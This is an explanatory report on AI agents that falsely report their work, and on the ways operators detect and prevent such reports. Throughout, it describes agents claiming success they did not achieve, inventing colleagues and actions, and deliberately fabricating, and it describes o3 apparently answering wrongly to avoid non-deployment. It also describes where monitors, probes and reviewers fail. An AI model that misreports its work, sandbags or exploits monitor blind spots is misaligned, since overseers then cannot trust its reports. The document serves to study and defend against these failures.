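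There is some direct evidence for this explanation. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In AgentDecept, the agent that faked the return label got a higher task score than one that told the user about the problem. When Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason and then use tools, its rate of invented tools rose from 34.8% to 90.2%, but the same training without the reasoning step raised it only to 41.4%. That result covers one small model, and although it shows that training can increase invention, it doesn't show that rewarding apparent success was the cause.

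If agents habitually claim success, they should overstate their work far more often than they understate it. The available data can't confirm this. OverclaimBench did not judge the reports of agents that had read from every file, so it could not have found an agent that wrongly admitted to a gap. Yang and colleagues drew their categories from claims that users had challenged, and users seldom complain that an agent has done more than it said. Anecdotes include errors in both directions. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed over 50 benchmark tests after doing a fraction of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed its own misplaced clicks on faulty software and gave up on tasks it could have done.

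The trained habit could also be the origin of either confabulation or deception, which differ in whether the agent treats its claim as true. An agent that reports that its tests passed, then runs them for the first time in its next step, was not treating its report as true. If there is no sign that it intended to deceive, "trained overclaiming" describes that report better than "confabulation".

### Changing what the agent expects

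Agents might misreport less when somebody can check. In Advani's data, they claimed success in 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of failures in telecom, where the simulated customer can see and change the device. Either dishonesty or carelessness could explain the difference. A dishonest agent might lie less when it is likely to be caught, and an honest but careless one would be corrected by a customer who still has no signal before the conversation ends. The telecom figure rests on 15 cases from a single type of task, and Advani treats the effect of checking as a hypothesis.

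An operator could separate the explanations by repeating the same job with one change at a time:

| Change | If it confabulates | If it deceives | If it has a trained habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It must list the files it opened before it reports | accurate list, corrected report | the list may be false too | accurate list, but the report may still claim everything |
| It learns that someone will check the log | little change, unless this makes it look at its record | fewer false claims | little change |
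| It also writes a private note on its progress | the same false claim in both | accurate note, false report | the note may be accurate |

These are predictions, and no published study appears to have tried all three changes on the same agents. If announcing a check also gives the agent new information about the job, the test will have the same problem as the telecom tasks.

*When Agents Lie* reports something like the private-note comparison in games that reward deception, where agents write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. In the conditions with the most deception, agents that broke an announced promise had already planned to do so in private more than 90% of the time. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its promises in another. An agent's intent to deceive can be easy to find when it has an incentive to deceive and somewhere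 private to plan.

### How far to trust the written reasoning

AI Village looked for cases in which one of its agents wrote that it intended to lie and then did so. After running 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each, it reported seeing none. It had seen plenty of self-serving falsehoods, which it declined to call lies.

A larger search changed that verdict. Tekofsky reports that the project later went through 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases (about one in 1,700 summaries) in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it, for example by giving a fake web address or reporting an action it never took. This shows that some of the falsehoods were deliberate, but we don't know what share, because nobody counted all the false claims and the summaries may have left out other statements of intent.

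Finding no stated intent to deceive is weak evidence of innocence for another reason. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the most false claims of success in Advani's data, reasoned at length in those runs, but it mostly argued that the requested action should have worked and never checked whether it had. A reader would find no plan to deceive in that reasoning, but could not tell whether the argument had led the model to its claim or merely justified it.

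A model's reasoning can also fit more than one explanation of its behaviour. In the discussion under *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a LessWrong post, people disagreed about why o3 gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions in tests after reading documents that said a high score would prevent its deployment. The post's defenders thought o3 had misunderstood what the user wanted, and pointed out that clearer documents ended the behaviour. A critic replied that o3 answered correctly when the threatened consequences were unrelated to its deployment or abilities, which confusion alone would not explain. The critic added that some change of wording can almost always make bad behaviour disappear.

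Neither side based its argument about o3 on the model's reasoning. The critic had found that the reasoning usually contained a range of conflicting rationales, and the defenders did not have all of it. Both sides warned against concluding too quickly that the model is misaligned or that it is merely confused.

### Classifying a single false report

With one report and one log, an operator can still narrow the possibilities by asking four questions in order:

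1. Did the agent have the contradicting evidence when it made the claim? If compaction had removed it, or only a subagent had seen it, the agent was not hiding it.
2. Do its earlier reasoning or actions show that it had noticed the problem? If they do, and the report denies or conceals the problem, the report looks like deception.
3. Did it go on to treat the claim as true, in its notes or its next steps? If so, and nothing suggests intent, it confabulated.
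4. Does the same claim turn up at the end of other runs, whatever the agent did in them? If so, a trained habit is the likeliest source.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 once reported that it had sent promotional emails for its online shop in the AI Village and had set up pages for the shop on Instagram and Google. A fan wrote to tell it that none of this had happened. If Sonnet 3.7 had been checking its inbox for replies to those emails before the fan wrote, it was treating its report as true and had confabulated. If it had started writing the emails for the first time before then, it was not treating the report as true.

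## Detecting false claims while the agent is running

An operator has to find out that a report is false before deciding whether it was confabulation, and finding out can depend on luck. For example, it took a message from a fan to reveal that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had never set up pages for its shop. An automatic detector might catch such claims before anyone acts on them. It can check a claim against records, read signals inside the model, have the agent review itself, or ask another agent.

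### Checking claims against the log

Yang and colleagues, who found unfaithful claims in more than a third of programming reports, also built a tool to find them, called FaithDetector. It uses GPT-6 Astra, which receives a complete report and the trajectory up to that point, but nothing that happened afterwards. The work has three steps:

1. Extract the claims. The model picks out the statements in the report that the log could support or contradict.
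2. Match the evidence. For each claim, it looks for log entries about the same object in the same version. In one of the cases behind the method, an agent pushed a fix and reported that it was "already on that PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes). The push was real, but the developers had merged that pull request over an hour before the fix existed.
3. Judge the scope. The model asks whether the evidence establishes everything the report claims. Another agent tested a plugin by itself, with a stand-in for the program it belonged to, and reported that it should start normally. The test had passed, but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it in the real program.

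FaithDetector then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and quotes the evidence for its label. Yang and colleagues ran it on 419 reports and could score 2,356 claims from 409 of them. As a baseline, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and logs and asked whether any claims were unfaithful.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
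| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Faithful claims it left alone | 97.76% | 95.83% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). The headline macro-F1 of 93.06% is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful claims (88.91%) and faithful ones (97.21%), so it partly reflects the easier task of recognising faithful claims.

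FaithDetector's lead of 12.64 points is well outside sampling error, but the study doesn't show what produced it. The error categories that guide the tool may have helped, or having the model go through the report claim by claim may have been enough.

One report described a list with "infinite scroll", although the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this error, which the simple request missed. But FaithDetector also flagged a report that installing some packages had created a certain file, because there was no direct evidence of the file. The annotators accepted that claim because the file had been missing before, the installation had succeeded, and such installations normally create it.

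Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector. Nearly all the reports in their source data come from Claude models, so an OpenAI model was mostly checking another company's agents. The result doesn't show how well a model would check its own reports.

### Comparing the environment before and after

A log records what the agent did, but the operator may also need to know whether it worked. State comparison answers this by looking at the systems the agent was supposed to change. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, use it to grade agents on 224 office tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Their software saves every record before the agent starts and again when it finishes, then computes

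added = after \ before

deleted = before \ after

changed = records with the same identifier but different contents,

where "after \ before" means the records that exist afterwards but did not exist before. The agent passes only if these lists contain the changes the task required and no others, apart from fields such as timestamps that the grader ignores.

Agent-Diff grades an agent's work rather than its honesty, but the same comparison can test the agent's claims. If an agent says it moved the budget meeting to Thursday, the calendar should contain a changed record for that meeting. The comparison doesn't use anything the agent wrote about its work, so the agent can't pass the check just by describing the work convincingly.

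The method misses actions that leave no lasting change, such as reading a file, or creating and then deleting a meeting between the two snapshots. Only the agent can change anything in the Agent-Diff copies, but colleagues in a real office edit the same calendar, so the operator also needs to know who made each change.

### When a missing record proves something

Suppose an agent says it phoned a supplier, but the log contains no such call. The missing entry proves the claim false only if the log would have recorded the call. It would have if the agent can phone only through a tool whose every use the harness records. If the agent can also call through a website or have a subagent call, the operator has to search the records of its web activity and its subagents too.

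Suppose that a fraction q of the agent's claims about calls are false and that the log captures a fraction k of real calls. If the log never contains invented calls, then the probability that a claim with no matching entry is false is

q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − k)].

If 5% of the agent's claims about calls are false and the log captures 90% of real calls, a claimed call that is missing from the log has only a 34% chance of being invented. If the log captures 99.9%, the chance is 98%. The same applies to claims about people. A name's absence from the staff directory is strong evidence against "Priya in finance", but weak evidence against "Priya, who is helping out this week", unless the directory includes temporary staff.

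### Reading the model's internal signals

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these numbers. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether an agent would falsely claim to have completed a task.

Researchers gave three open models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, tasks that were impossible as stated and similar tasks that the agents could complete. In the impossible tasks, for example, the file was unreadable or irrelevant, or the agent could not download it. Of 3,210 usable runs, 940 ended with a false claim of completion.

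At each step, the system records one layer's hidden state at the last token of the input, just before the model writes anything. It joins three pieces into one long vector z: the state from the first step, a weighted average of the two or three most recent steps, and the state from the current step. The probe then computes

risk = σ(w · z + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A risk above 0.5 raises an alarm. The calculation takes less than a fifth of a millisecond, so it can run at every step, before there is a report to check.

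Xu and colleagues measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen false report gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen faithful one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The probes scored between 0.909 and 0.934, while the best language model judges scored between 0.825 and 0.844 on the same agents. At a risk-score threshold of 0.5, the probes caught 83% to 88% of the false reports, and about a quarter of the reports they flagged were faithful. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, are much older than the model behind FaithDetector, so a current judge might do better than the probes.

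The mix of tasks also makes the AUC look better than it is. About 63% of the faithful runs were successes on possible tasks, and the rest were honest admissions of failure. A probe that detected only whether a task was possible would rank every success correctly and guess on the admissions, which gives

0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 0.5 ≈ 0.82.

The real probes did better than this, so they must have detected some difference between honest and false reports of failed tasks. But their score for telling those reports apart is probably lower than 0.9.

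A probe may also be responding to the prompt rather than to anything the model has worked out. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested for this by comparing probes with classifiers that saw only the question and basic facts about it, such as its subject. The probes had to predict whether a model was about to refuse a question or give a wrong answer. They beat the best of these classifiers by 7.4 percentage points on one small Qwen model and 16.3 on a Gemma model, but had no clear advantage on a Llama model. The Qwen probe's advantage shrank to about three points or less when it had to predict whether an answer would be correct. Xu and colleagues compared their probes with judges, not with classifiers of this kind.

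Probes do not always work on new tasks. When Xu and colleagues left all web research tasks out of training, the probe for Qwen3-8B scored 0.498 on them, no better than guessing. Adding four labelled examples for each combination of prompt and outcome raised the score to 0.842. On PDF tasks, the same probe scored 0.902 without any added examples. An operator would therefore need labelled examples of agents inventing colleagues before expecting a probe to detect this behaviour, and no such collection appears to exist.

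The probe can be badly wrong even on familiar tasks. One agent had to find the last ingredient in a puzzle by reading a presentation that contained only filler text. It answered "Philosopher's Stone" without mentioning the filler, and the probe gave this answer a risk below 0.001.

When MCAIR raises an alarm, it also makes the agent check its history before continuing. On the impossible tasks, with a prompt telling it not to give up, Qwen3-8B made false reports in 80.9% of runs without MCAIR and 19.7% with it. Replacing that prompt with an instruction to report failures honestly reduced the rate to 33.1% without any probe, and using MCAIR with the honesty instruction reduced it to 9.8%. The study did not test the same history check without the probe, so the check itself may account for most of MCAIR's reduction.

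A probe works only with the model it was trained on. It also needs access to the model's hidden states, so an operator who uses a closed model through its maker's interface can't install one.

### Asking the agent

The operator can ask an agent how confident it is, have it review its report, or ask it to explain what went wrong. Stated confidence predicted accuracy poorly in the delayed word-pair tests, and the probabilities a model assigns to its own words are not much better. Kazei found that the small Qwen model gave its tokens an average probability of about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in other answers, and the two distributions overlapped heavily.

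Self-review can help if the operator compares a model only with itself. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave 12 models three facts about a user and asked for something personal, such as a description of the user's apartment. Each model then reviewed its own response and marked the claims that went beyond the evidence. An independent judge, Claude Opus 4.7, found that the share of claims that went beyond the evidence ranged from 35% to 49% across the models.

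Models that reported more of these unsupported claims did not make more of them, according to the judge. Qwen3-8B marked 13.0% of its own claims as unsupported, the lowest share of any model, but the judge marked 48.7%, the highest. Kimi-K2.5 marked 58.2% of its own claims, and the judge marked 43.1%. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.60. The 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship, but these results give no reason to prefer a model that reports few errors.

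The reviews were more useful for comparing responses from the same model. Sun and colleagues tested whether a model marked more claims in the responses where the judge found more problems. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, nine of the 12 models scored above 0.75, though Qwen3-8B scored 0.58. An operator could therefore use an agent's own reviews to decide which of its reports to read first.

The wording of the request also matters. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer about the user and link each inference to evidence, the judge rejected fewer than 5% of the inferences. The same models made many more unsupported claims when asked to write a letter or a dating profile. Asking an agent for the log entry behind each claim may therefore work better than asking whether its report is accurate.

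This study is the closest to the case of invented contacts, because it tests made-up facts about people. But the users were part of the set-up, and a task like describing an unseen apartment almost requires making things up. An agent that invents a whole person without being asked may review its claim about that person differently.

Agents are even less reliable when they explain what went wrong. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, altered the hidden states of two large open models to push them towards a concept such as "bread". They told the models that a researcher might inject a thought, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. The paper writes the alteration as

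h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original hidden state, v is the pattern for the concept and α is the strength of the push.

With the injection at the most favourable layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in 53.9% of trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither model reported one in trials without an injection (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials, and Llama in at most 12.9%. Of Qwen's wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple", whatever the injected concept was. Wrong guesses also tended to come earlier in the response than correct ones.

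Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detected something unusual but could not identify it, and made up the rest. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) interprets their results the same way. The original study of injected thoughts, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also suggested that models might detect anomalies, but noted that they detect some concepts better than others, so the ability may not be general.

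Some of the detections may not be genuine. At one setting that worked well for detection, the altered Qwen model also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. And an altered hidden state is very different from a false sentence in a memory file, so the experiment can't show whether agents notice false notes. It does suggest that when an agent says something is wrong, the operator should look into it but not accept the agent's explanation without evidence. Claudius, for example, claimed that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke.

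A harness could flag every statement about the past that an agent makes without first searching its records. Agents sometimes report afterwards that they should have checked. astral100, an AI agent that writes a blog, describes another agent, Brad, that invented a feeling when asked about the saddest it had ever been. Brad later admitted that it hadn't used its memory search tool, and it counted the searches it had skipped. Such accounts are weak evidence about how agents work, since, as the blog says, agents may describe themselves in similar ways because they learned from similar text. But a harness could count the skipped searches without the agent's help.

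### Asking another agent

A second agent helps detect false claims only if it has evidence the first one lacks, or makes different mistakes. In the AI Village, four agents searched for o3's mailing list, but their agreement wasn't independent evidence, because it all came from o3's message. A reviewer that reads the same notes as the first agent will have the same problem.

Using the same model twice is also risky. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fraction m of false claims, and the correlation between their misses is r. Both miss the same claim with probability

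m² + r m(1 − m).

In a hypothetical case where two reviewers each miss 20% of false claims, both miss 4% of the claims if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%, and if they always make the same mistakes, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. Copies of one model are likely to have strongly correlated errors because they have the same training and read the same text.

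Different models can make the same mistake if the same thing misleads them. Advani had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read customer service logs and judge whether the agent had completed its task. None scored above 0.65 at separating false claims of success from real successes, where guessing would score 0.5. Confident closing messages misled them. Hiding the last message raised Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.576 to 0.640, and giving it the full task specification along with the log brought its score to only 0.632.

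Advani trained much simpler classifiers on the words in labelled logs, and they did better than the judges, scoring about 0.83 on new tasks. When an operator reviewed the 10% of runs that looked most suspicious, one of these classifiers found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half the runs it flagged were fine. A classifier trained on airline tasks did much worse on retail tasks, and vice versa, until it had 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting.

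FaithDetector and Advani's judges both use a language model to read a log, but FaithDetector works far better. It uses a newer model and checks whether the log supports each claim, while Advani's judges decide whether the whole task succeeded. The two studies also cover different tasks, so it is unclear which difference matters most. Requiring a reviewer to quote its evidence also helps, because a person can check the quotation.

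### How many alarms are correct

An alarm is less trustworthy when false claims are rare. If a detector catches a fraction s of false claims (its sensitivity) and leaves alone a fraction c of true ones (its specificity), and a fraction p of all claims are false, then

precision = sp / [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)].

FaithDetector's sensitivity is 0.8698 and its specificity is 0.9776. If 37% of 10,000 single-claim reports are false, the detector catches about 3,218 of the 3,700 false reports and wrongly flags 141 of the 6,300 true ones, so 96% of its alarms are correct. If only 5% are false, it catches 435 of the 500 false reports and wrongly flags 213 of the 9,500 true ones, so only 67% of its alarms are correct.

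Real reports contain more claims. Yang and colleagues scored nearly six per report, and each true claim is another chance for a false alarm. If the errors are independent, a completely accurate report with six claims sets off at least one false alarm with probability

1 − 0.9776⁶ ≈ 0.127.

| Share of reports that are false | Correct alarms, one claim per report | Correct alarms, six claims per report |
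|---|---|---|
| 37% | 96% | 80% |
| 5% | 67% | 26% |

The last column assumes that each false report contains one false claim, and counts each report once. Precision would be higher if false alarms were concentrated in a few reports. Even so, an operator whose agents are mostly honest should expect many alarms to be wrong, even though the detector is no worse.

Agents probably invent colleagues much less often than they overstate their work. If one claim in a thousand named a nonexistent person and the rest were true, FaithDetector would raise about 26 false alarms for each invented person it caught, assuming it caught these inventions as often as it catches other false claims. Looking up every name in a directory would take less compute and be more reliable.

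### Which check to use first

It makes sense to start with cheap checks that can settle the question, and to use the others mainly to decide what to read.

| Check | What it can settle | What it has been tested on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look at the agent's tools and permissions | whether the agent could have done it at all | no detection study; it would have exposed o3's phone |
| 2. Look up the person, message or meeting | whether they exist, if the record is complete | no detection study; it would have exposed Claudius's Sarah |
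| 3. Compare the state before and after | whether a lasting change happened | task results, such as refunds |
| 4. Check each claim against the trajectory | whether the log supports the report | coding agents' work reports |
| 5. Run a probe or text classifier | nothing alone; it picks out suspicious runs | claims to have finished a task |
| 6. Ask the agent for its evidence | nothing, until someone checks the evidence | unsupported facts about users |
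| 7. Ask a different model | nothing, unless it can quote a record | task results |

No published work appears to test these checks on invented contacts or false identities. False claims about having a body should be easy to catch, since the operator knows that the agent has no desk and can't wear a blazer. Invented contacts are harder to catch, because an ordinary name looks the same whether or not the person exists.

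An operator can test a detector before relying on it by adding invented colleagues to copies of real reports and logs and counting how many it finds. The invented names should sound as ordinary as Sarah. Some copies should also include real but rarely mentioned colleagues, to measure how often the detector wrongly flags real people.

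## Tying an agent's beliefs to records it did not invent

A detector can catch a false claim only after the agent has made it. To prevent such claims, an operator can ground the agent, which means tying what it believes and reports to evidence it did not write. The table lists the main measures in the order an operator would build them.

| Measure | False belief it should prevent | What researchers have tested |
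|---|---|---|
| Records the agent can read but not freely change | an invented contact, order or ability | access decisions, in one small experiment with older models |
| Labels showing where each note came from | a guess that turns into a fact | whether labels stop falsehoods planted by outsiders |
| A check on stored facts before the agent acts | a wrong or outdated note | success on programming tasks with one false record |
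| An explicit list of current beliefs | a contradictory picture of the task | task success |
| Deleting old tool output before using summaries | errors that a summary adds | cost and task success |
| Message roles the model can't forge, and retained reasoning | an invented instruction or explanation | no direct test; both are sensible engineering |

None of these experiments counted invented colleagues or meetings.

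### Records the agent can't freely write

The operator can keep facts about people, orders and the agent's abilities in records that the agent doesn't maintain. The staff directory comes from the personnel department, the order list from the payment system and the list of tools from the harness. The agent can read these records and propose changes, but a person or another program has to approve them. The harness can also block actions that conflict with the records. If the purchasing tool rejects any approver who isn't in the directory, an agent that has invented an approver can't buy anything in that person's name, though it can still tell a customer about them.

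*Manufactured Confidence* tested a second source of this kind, an authoritative directory, with agents that decided who could use a system. Their memory wrongly listed a user called Alice as an administrator. Telling the models to distrust their memory made them refer every request to a human, even when the memory was correct. But when the agents also had the directory, the three models tested got every decision right and referred none, even without a warning about the memory. However, the directory was always correct, and each model made only 30 decisions.

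Anthropic introduced several measures of this kind in the second phase of its shop experiment, after Claudius had invented a restocking contact in the first. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a new system for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders, and an inventory that always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius also had to research prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Previously, it had tended to quote a low price and an optimistic delivery date immediately. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on, and Anthropic counts the required procedures among the most effective changes.

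These results don't show what effect grounding had, because much else changed. Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, rewrote the instructions, and added one agent as a manager and another to design merchandise. The employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts. Moreover, a shop can make more money even if its agent invents people as often as before. Anthropic gives no rate of confabulation for either phase, so readers can't tell whether it fell. Testing the effect of grounding would require running the same model with and without the records and counting the false claims in its logs.

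Records help only with the facts they contain. During a vote on a name for the manager agent, one employee told Claudius that their entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius believed this without evidence, and later announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the real chief executive. Customer records could not have shown that either claim was false, but a tally of the ballots could have.

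### Labels on notes

Much of what an agent learns has no official record and ends up in its notes. A provenance label on each note records its source and date. *From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends also storing which agent wrote the note, what evidence supports it, how the agent derived it and how it has changed since. If a user says that a supplier gives refunds, *The Situated Identity Test* (2026) would have the agent store that the user said so on that date, which leaves open whether the claim is true.

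These labels have to survive compaction. *Eywa* (2026), a memory system, stores each original message with its role, user and time in a layer that nothing can rewrite. It keeps the beliefs drawn from those messages in a second layer, which it can revise, and links each belief to its source messages. If a summary is wrong, the messages that contradict it are still intact.

He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, add rules about how labels may change. They give different types to an event the agent observed, a statement someone made and the agent's own hypothesis. Nothing that depends on a hypothesis can later become an observation or a statement. Under this rule, o3's placeholder data in the AI Village would have remained a placeholder however often o3 summarised it. Two notes count as independent evidence only if both have recognised original sources and

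Rᵤ ∩ Rᵥ = ∅,

where Rᵤ and Rᵥ are the sets of sources behind the two notes. The many copies of Kyle's invented career at HurumoAI would fail this test, since they share one source.

He and Yu tried their rules on 24 hand-written cases. The rules stopped all 19 claims they should have stopped and let through all five that had support. A simpler check for a source tag stopped only one of the 19. The test didn't involve a language model, so it shows that the rules work once items are labeled correctly, but not that a model would label them correctly.

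Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, calculate labels automatically. Every entry has a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (from outside, such as a web page). When the agent writes a new entry c, the system records each earlier entry p that the agent had in view, and gives it a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for its influence. The new level is

trust(c) = max trust(p), over all p with w(p, c) > τ,

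where τ is a threshold. Suppose an agent summarises a web page at level 3. If the page has a weight of 0.8 and the threshold is 0.3, the summary is at level 3 too, and the system can refuse a payment that relies on it. The bookkeeping takes less than a millisecond per operation, though estimating the weights may require an extra call to a model. In simulations with scripted attacks, the system stopped all three kinds of memory poisoning that Ouyang and Hou tried.

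It would not stop an invented colleague, because a new entry counts as trusted when no earlier entry has enough weight. An invented Priya would therefore get the most trusted level. Ouyang and Hou note that an operator can reverse this default, though this causes more false alarms, and anyone worried about confabulation should do so. Even that may not be enough, because the simplest weighting gives everything the agent has just read a weight of 1, so an invention written after reading trusted messages would inherit their trust.

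### Showing labels or enforcing them

A model can ignore a label on its notes. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured how often six models did so in a simulated office job of 60 sessions. Outside documents contained false items, such as a wrong bank account for a supplier, and a later request concerned the same subject. In one condition, the models could see labels on their notes. In another, the software also blocked any action based on an untrusted note until the user confirmed it. The table gives the share of 150 planted items that later caused a wrong action.

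| Model | No labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Llama's remaining 5% came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. In all 990 cases where a model had both a trusted and an untrusted note in view and used one of them, it used the trusted one. Labels therefore failed mainly when the agent had no trusted note available, which is another reason to build the authoritative records first.

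Enforcement takes up the user's time. With no planted items, the models had completed 89% to 100% of requests correctly without involving the user, and with enforcement each of the six completed 86%. Each genuine fact from outside required one exchange with the user, after which the system stored it as the user's own statement. The cautious models did worse when labels were shown but not enforced, and Gemini fell to 70%. The software kept merging the user's answers with untrusted notes and labeling the merged entry untrusted, so Gemini asked again. More than half of its exchanges were about something the user had already supplied.

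Motwani planted falsehoods in documents, so the experiment doesn't show whether labels stop an agent from believing things it made up. The simulated user also always had the right answer.

### One contact, stored two ways

Suppose an agent that orders supplies writes this note: "Dana at Northgate handles our orders and can give us 10% off." In a later session it has no way to tell whether Dana wrote to it, a colleague mentioned her or it made her up. A more careful system would store the contact like this:

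| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Dana Reyes takes orders for Northgate Supplies |
| Source | email from a Northgate address |
| Date | 3 March |
| Evidence | message 4471 in the agent's inbox |
| Expires | 3 June, unless someone confirms it |

The discount becomes a separate entry because it needs its own evidence. The harness has to copy the source, date and message number from the mail system and check that the message names Dana. If the model fills in these fields itself, it can invent a message number as easily as it can invent a person.

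| What is wrong | What the second form does |
|---|---|
| The agent invented Dana | blocks it, because no message names her |
| The agent guessed the discount | stores it as a guess |
| Dana left the firm in April | lets it through until 3 June |
| The email was fraudulent | lets it through |
| The email said only that Dana *might* take over orders | lets it through, unless someone compares the claim with the message |
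| The agent later reports a phone call with Dana that never took place | lets it through, since Dana is real |

The free-text note lets all six through. Dana's departure illustrates a general limit of labels. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a genuine booking confirmation is still traceable to its source after the booking is cancelled. An expiry date limits how long such an entry can do harm, but it also removes good entries. When untrusted notes expired after 20 sessions in Motwani's experiment, three models that had previously never lacked a needed detail lacked one in 1% to 4% of requests.

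No published study appears to have tested this kind of entry against invented contacts.

### Checking a stored fact before acting on it

An agent can also verify a stored fact at the moment it matters. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, built a check that runs between an agent's decision and its action:

1. The agent proposes an action. For example, it may want to overwrite the history of a shared code branch because its memory says that the branch is unprotected.
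2. The system removes or changes one stored record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the plan changes, it depended on that record.
3. The system compares those records with the actual project, or asks the developer about things only a person can know.
4. It corrects any false record, keeps the old version with the evidence, and has the agent plan once more. A separate check then decides whether the new action can go ahead.

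They tested this on 150 programming tasks, changing one record in the agent's memory:

| Condition | Correct and safe | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| true record | 80.7% | 0% |
| false record | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| record deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| false record, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Deleting the doubtful record made the agent safer but hardly more successful, because the agent then lacked information it needed. StateWise did better than the agent with a true record, so its lookups and questions probably supplied other useful information.

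Telling the agent to check was much less effective than using StateWise. In a separate comparison, an agent with that instruction checked the project's current state in 105 of 150 tasks and got 42.0% of the tasks right, while StateWise got 88.7%. Peng and colleagues also ran series of four tasks, each starting with a false record, and wiped everything except the agent's memory between tasks. StateWise completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly. MemLineage completed 1.0%, the same as no protection, presumably because it checks where a record came from and not whether it is still true.

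These tests used one false record at a time and a simulated developer, and a program could look up most of the disputed facts. StateWise would need a directory to consult or a person to ask before it could catch an invented colleague. It also adds substantial overhead, since each suspect record requires another round of planning.

### Writing beliefs down

StateWise checks individual records. A broader approach has the agent write out its whole belief state. In theory this is a probability for every possible state s of the world, given the history h so far:

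bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | hₜ).

No agent can list every possible state, so the agent in *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a structured list of the things that matter to its task, their condition and how they are related. Each condition and relation has a source and a confidence level. The list also includes what the agent still has to find out and do. After each action the agent drafts an update, and a second component checks the draft for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for conflicts with what the agent has just observed. The agent then revises the draft.

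The system beat every alternative on four benchmarks with three models. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded in 62.7% of tasks with its full history, 72.4% with the best rival method and 88.8% with the belief state. Without the consistency check, the last figure fell to 73.9%, so writing beliefs down helped much less when nothing checked them. The check made less than a point of difference in medical diagnosis, and the stronger GLM-5.3 gained only about four points in ALFWorld from the whole system. The system also used 5.06 times as many tokens as the full history on a benchmark about computer faults.

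Some other written belief states have done badly. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, tested two that record how uncertain the agent is, and these succeeded in 6.0% and 30.5% of ALFWorld tasks. A small model trained on the same benchmark and given its full history succeeded in 62.5%. A third written method reached 86.5%, so results depend heavily on the details of the method. Ding and colleagues' own system scored 92.5%, but it stores beliefs as lists of numbers, which an operator could not read to check for invented colleagues.

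### Shortening the history

Operators of long-running agents eventually have to shorten the history, and they can choose what to remove. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries with masking, a form of tool-result clearing that keeps all of the agent's reasoning. With Qwen3-Coder on 500 programming tasks, the full history cost $1.29 per task and solved 53.4%. Masking cost $0.61 and solved 54.8%, and summaries cost $0.64 and solved 53.8%. Across five model set-ups, summaries were never significantly better than masking. With two models, summaries also made runs about 15% longer, possibly because they hid signs of failure that would otherwise have led the agent to stop.

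The experiment did not measure whether agents invented facts. Masking avoids the errors that come from rewriting, but it deletes tool output, which the agent did not write, and keeps all of the agent's guesses. Tool output made up about 84% of a typical turn in these tasks, so after masking, the older part of the history is mostly the agent's own words. A sensible precaution is to include in each placeholder a reference to the log entry that holds the original output, so the agent can retrieve it. Lindenbauer and colleagues also tried masking first and summarising the unmasked history only as a last resort. On 50 tasks, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone.

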